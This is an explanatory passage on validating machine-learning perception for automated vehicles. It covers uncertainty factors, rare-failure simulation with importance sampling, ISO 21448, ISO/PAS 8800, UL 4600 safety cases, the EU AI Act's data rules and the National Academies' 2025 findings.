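
The list of attributes can't be complete either, because, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, the possible textures and colours in a street scene are practically infinite. They suggest using the design domain to decide where and when to record, and recording varied real drives to capture the unlisted details at random. Test tracks and simulators provide fewer of these details. A gap between the data and the world always remains, and engineers have to analyse it and reduce its effects.

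Missing scenes are only one source of error. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, name seven factors that make a learned perception system uncertain. Applied to pedestrians, they raise these questions:

| Factor | Question for the engineers | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Does "pedestrian" include someone on a skateboard? | Expert review, disagreements between labellers |
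| Development scenes | Which people and conditions are in the data? | Counts for each attribute and combination |
| The situation itself | How much of the person is visible? | Tests at different distances and levels of occlusion |
| Sensors | Does enough information reach the car? | Tests with changed resolution, noise or alignment |
| Labels | Did the annotators mark the person correctly? | Independent labels for the same image |
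| Model | What did the network learn from the examples? | Confidence measures, analysis of errors |
| Use | Do real journeys resemble the training data? | Frequency of unfamiliar inputs on the road |

The factors affect one another. If the definition of a pedestrian is vague, labellers will disagree and the recording team won't know which scenes to look for. An engineer who blames every missed detection on a lack of data will then collect more images, which will be labelled just as inconsistently.

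The framework comes from a position paper, which gives no formula for combining the seven factors into one risk estimate. Some of the evidence is also hard to get. For example, counting unfamiliar inputs on the road requires a program that recognises them, and the methods tested on DriveOSS recognised them poorly. The list is still useful because it shows which factors a good test score doesn't measure.

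### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Simulation lets engineers concentrate on the dangerous cases. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, explains a three-step method that DNV helped develop. First, engineers use a statistical model of early test results to estimate where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, and to choose further tests near it. They then run many tests in the region where failures look likely. Finally, they correct for having tested that region so heavily.

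The correction, called importance sampling, gives each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the scene in normal use / probability of the scene in the test

Suppose the dangerous region makes up 1 in 1,000 ordinary scenes, and the car fails in a tenth of those dangerous scenes and nowhere else. The true failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary tests would produce about one failure. If engineers instead draw half of the 10,000 tests from the dangerous region, they will see about 500 failures. Dangerous scenes are about 500 times as common in this test as in real use, so each failure is given a weight of about 1/500. Adding the weights and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, with an error of about 4 or 5 per cent.

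The other half of the tests follow normal use, in case a dangerous region is missing from the model. These tests give only weak protection against rare failures. If 5,000 of them find no failure outside the known region, the 3/n rule still allows a failure rate of 6 in 10,000 there, six times the rate the engineers have measured. The method is therefore little better than ordinary testing for hazards that the search has missed, although it is very efficient for those it has found.

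DNV reports that the method gave more stable estimates and tighter limits than ordinary random testing in two case studies, one of a car braking behind another and one of a drone holding its height. Both studies concern control rather than object recognition. For object recognition, the simulator would also have to produce images that cause the same detector errors as real ones. DNV sells assurance services, so it has an interest in the method, but it states plainly that the result holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the assumed frequencies match real use.

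### What the standards require

The standard for components that work as designed but still misjudge their surroundings is now ISO 21448. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour:

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A parked car in daylight, which the detector finds | A low sun that the engineers know will blind the camera |
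| Unknown | A strange vehicle that nobody tested, which the car happens to avoid | A mattress that the detector labels as road, before anyone has noticed the fault |

Developers try to make known hazards safe and to discover unknown ones. Abrecht and colleagues explain that developers must also show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and keep monitoring the cars in service to check their estimate of that risk. The standard covers the consequences of an error as well as the error itself. For example, if a detector mistakes a new kind of stop sign for another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops.

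ISO 21448 doesn't make the unknown hazards easier to count. Months of testing may reveal no new hazards because few are left, or because the cars stayed on familiar streets.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers weaknesses such as poor generalisation, and recommends measures that include redundancy, robustness tests and artificially varied training data. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars, but conclude that the existing standards together don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

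The American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might claim that its car will not hit wheelchair users at junctions within the car's operating area. It could support this claim with counts of wheelchair users in the training data for each kind of weather and light, a measured miss rate on new recordings, and tests of a separate obstacle check with the detector switched off.

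A reviewer can then challenge each step. If all the recordings show students acting in one parking lot, the counts don't support the claim. If fog can make both the detector and the obstacle check fail, the developer can't multiply their miss rates to estimate how often both will miss. A safety case thus makes the inductive step visible, which an accuracy score alone does not. But the developer writes the argument and selects the evidence, so the value of the review depends heavily on whether the reviewer is independent and has access to the data.

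Waymo says it uses a safety case to show an "absence of unreasonable risk" before it releases a system, and uses the crash figures as a check afterwards. Koopman finds this criterion useful but insufficient, because in practice regulators look for a specific defect that a recall can fix. He imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads might become more dangerous than they are now, even though no one could identify a specific defect.

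### What European law requires of the data

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its requirements for high-risk systems to cars only indirectly, though Pavlitska and colleagues describe it as requiring robustness and human oversight in high-risk applications such as automated driving. Under the Act, makers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and test data that is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, which is in effect a legal requirement for coverage. But vehicles have their own approval law, and the European Commission need only take such requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

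The 2024 text treated machinery differently. It applied the data requirement directly to a learned system that was a safety component of a machine needing an outside body's approval, which could include a detector that stops a robot arm when a worker comes near. However, amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Regulators therefore cannot yet enforce the data requirement against the maker of such a robot.

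The phrase "sufficiently representative" also doesn't specify how many examples of rare cases a dataset needs. A dataset can have exactly the same share of wheelchair users as the street and still contain too few to learn from. For safety, developers often need a training set that deliberately includes a much higher share of rare and dangerous cases than the street does, and a separate test set in which they know how often each kind of case occurs.

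### The National Academies' verdict

The US National Academies reviewed the use of machine learning where mistakes can kill. Their report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), defines a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. Engineers can't set that level alone, and it differs between uses. For commercial jets in 2022, the risk was so low that a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

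In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), the committee's chair, George Pappas, said that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent accuracy, whereas engineers of safety-critical systems want an error rate of one in a billion. He concluded that machine learning can't yet provide the reliability such systems need.

The gap is real, but these two numbers don't measure it well. At 12 images a second, a detector that is wrong on 3 per cent of them makes about 1,300 errors an hour. Most do no harm, because the next image corrects them or the object is far from the car's path. Waymo's record shows that a complete vehicle can be much safer than such an error rate suggests. A detector's accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a car is safe or dangerous.

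Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, explained the gap by saying that machine-learning researchers have generally worked on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. He criticised the practice of training on data that companies happen to have collected in the course of business. Developers should instead gather data that covers the conditions in which the system will be used, including the full range of weather and light.

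The committee doesn't expect better data to be enough. It wants systems to estimate their own uncertainty, so that a car slows down and takes more pictures when it can't identify something. It also wants backup strategies for when the model is probably wrong, and an outer loop in which the operator detects new kinds of object, collects examples, retrains the model and validates it again. Repeating the validation matters because retraining changes the system that the earlier tests covered. Detecting new kinds of object is still a research problem, as the failures of current monitors show.

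Jonathan How, another member, called the existing rules for machine learning in such systems inadequate and urged companies to report near misses as well as accidents. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so reporting them could expose a weakness much sooner, if companies define and count them the same way.

American crash data falls short even of that. Teoh and colleagues had to remove duplicates from 1,692 reports to get 977 separate incidents, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. Teoh and colleagues call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. They want the regulator to require mileage figures by month and place, and to mark one complete record for each crash, so that researchers could calculate every company's crash rate as soon as the data appeared.
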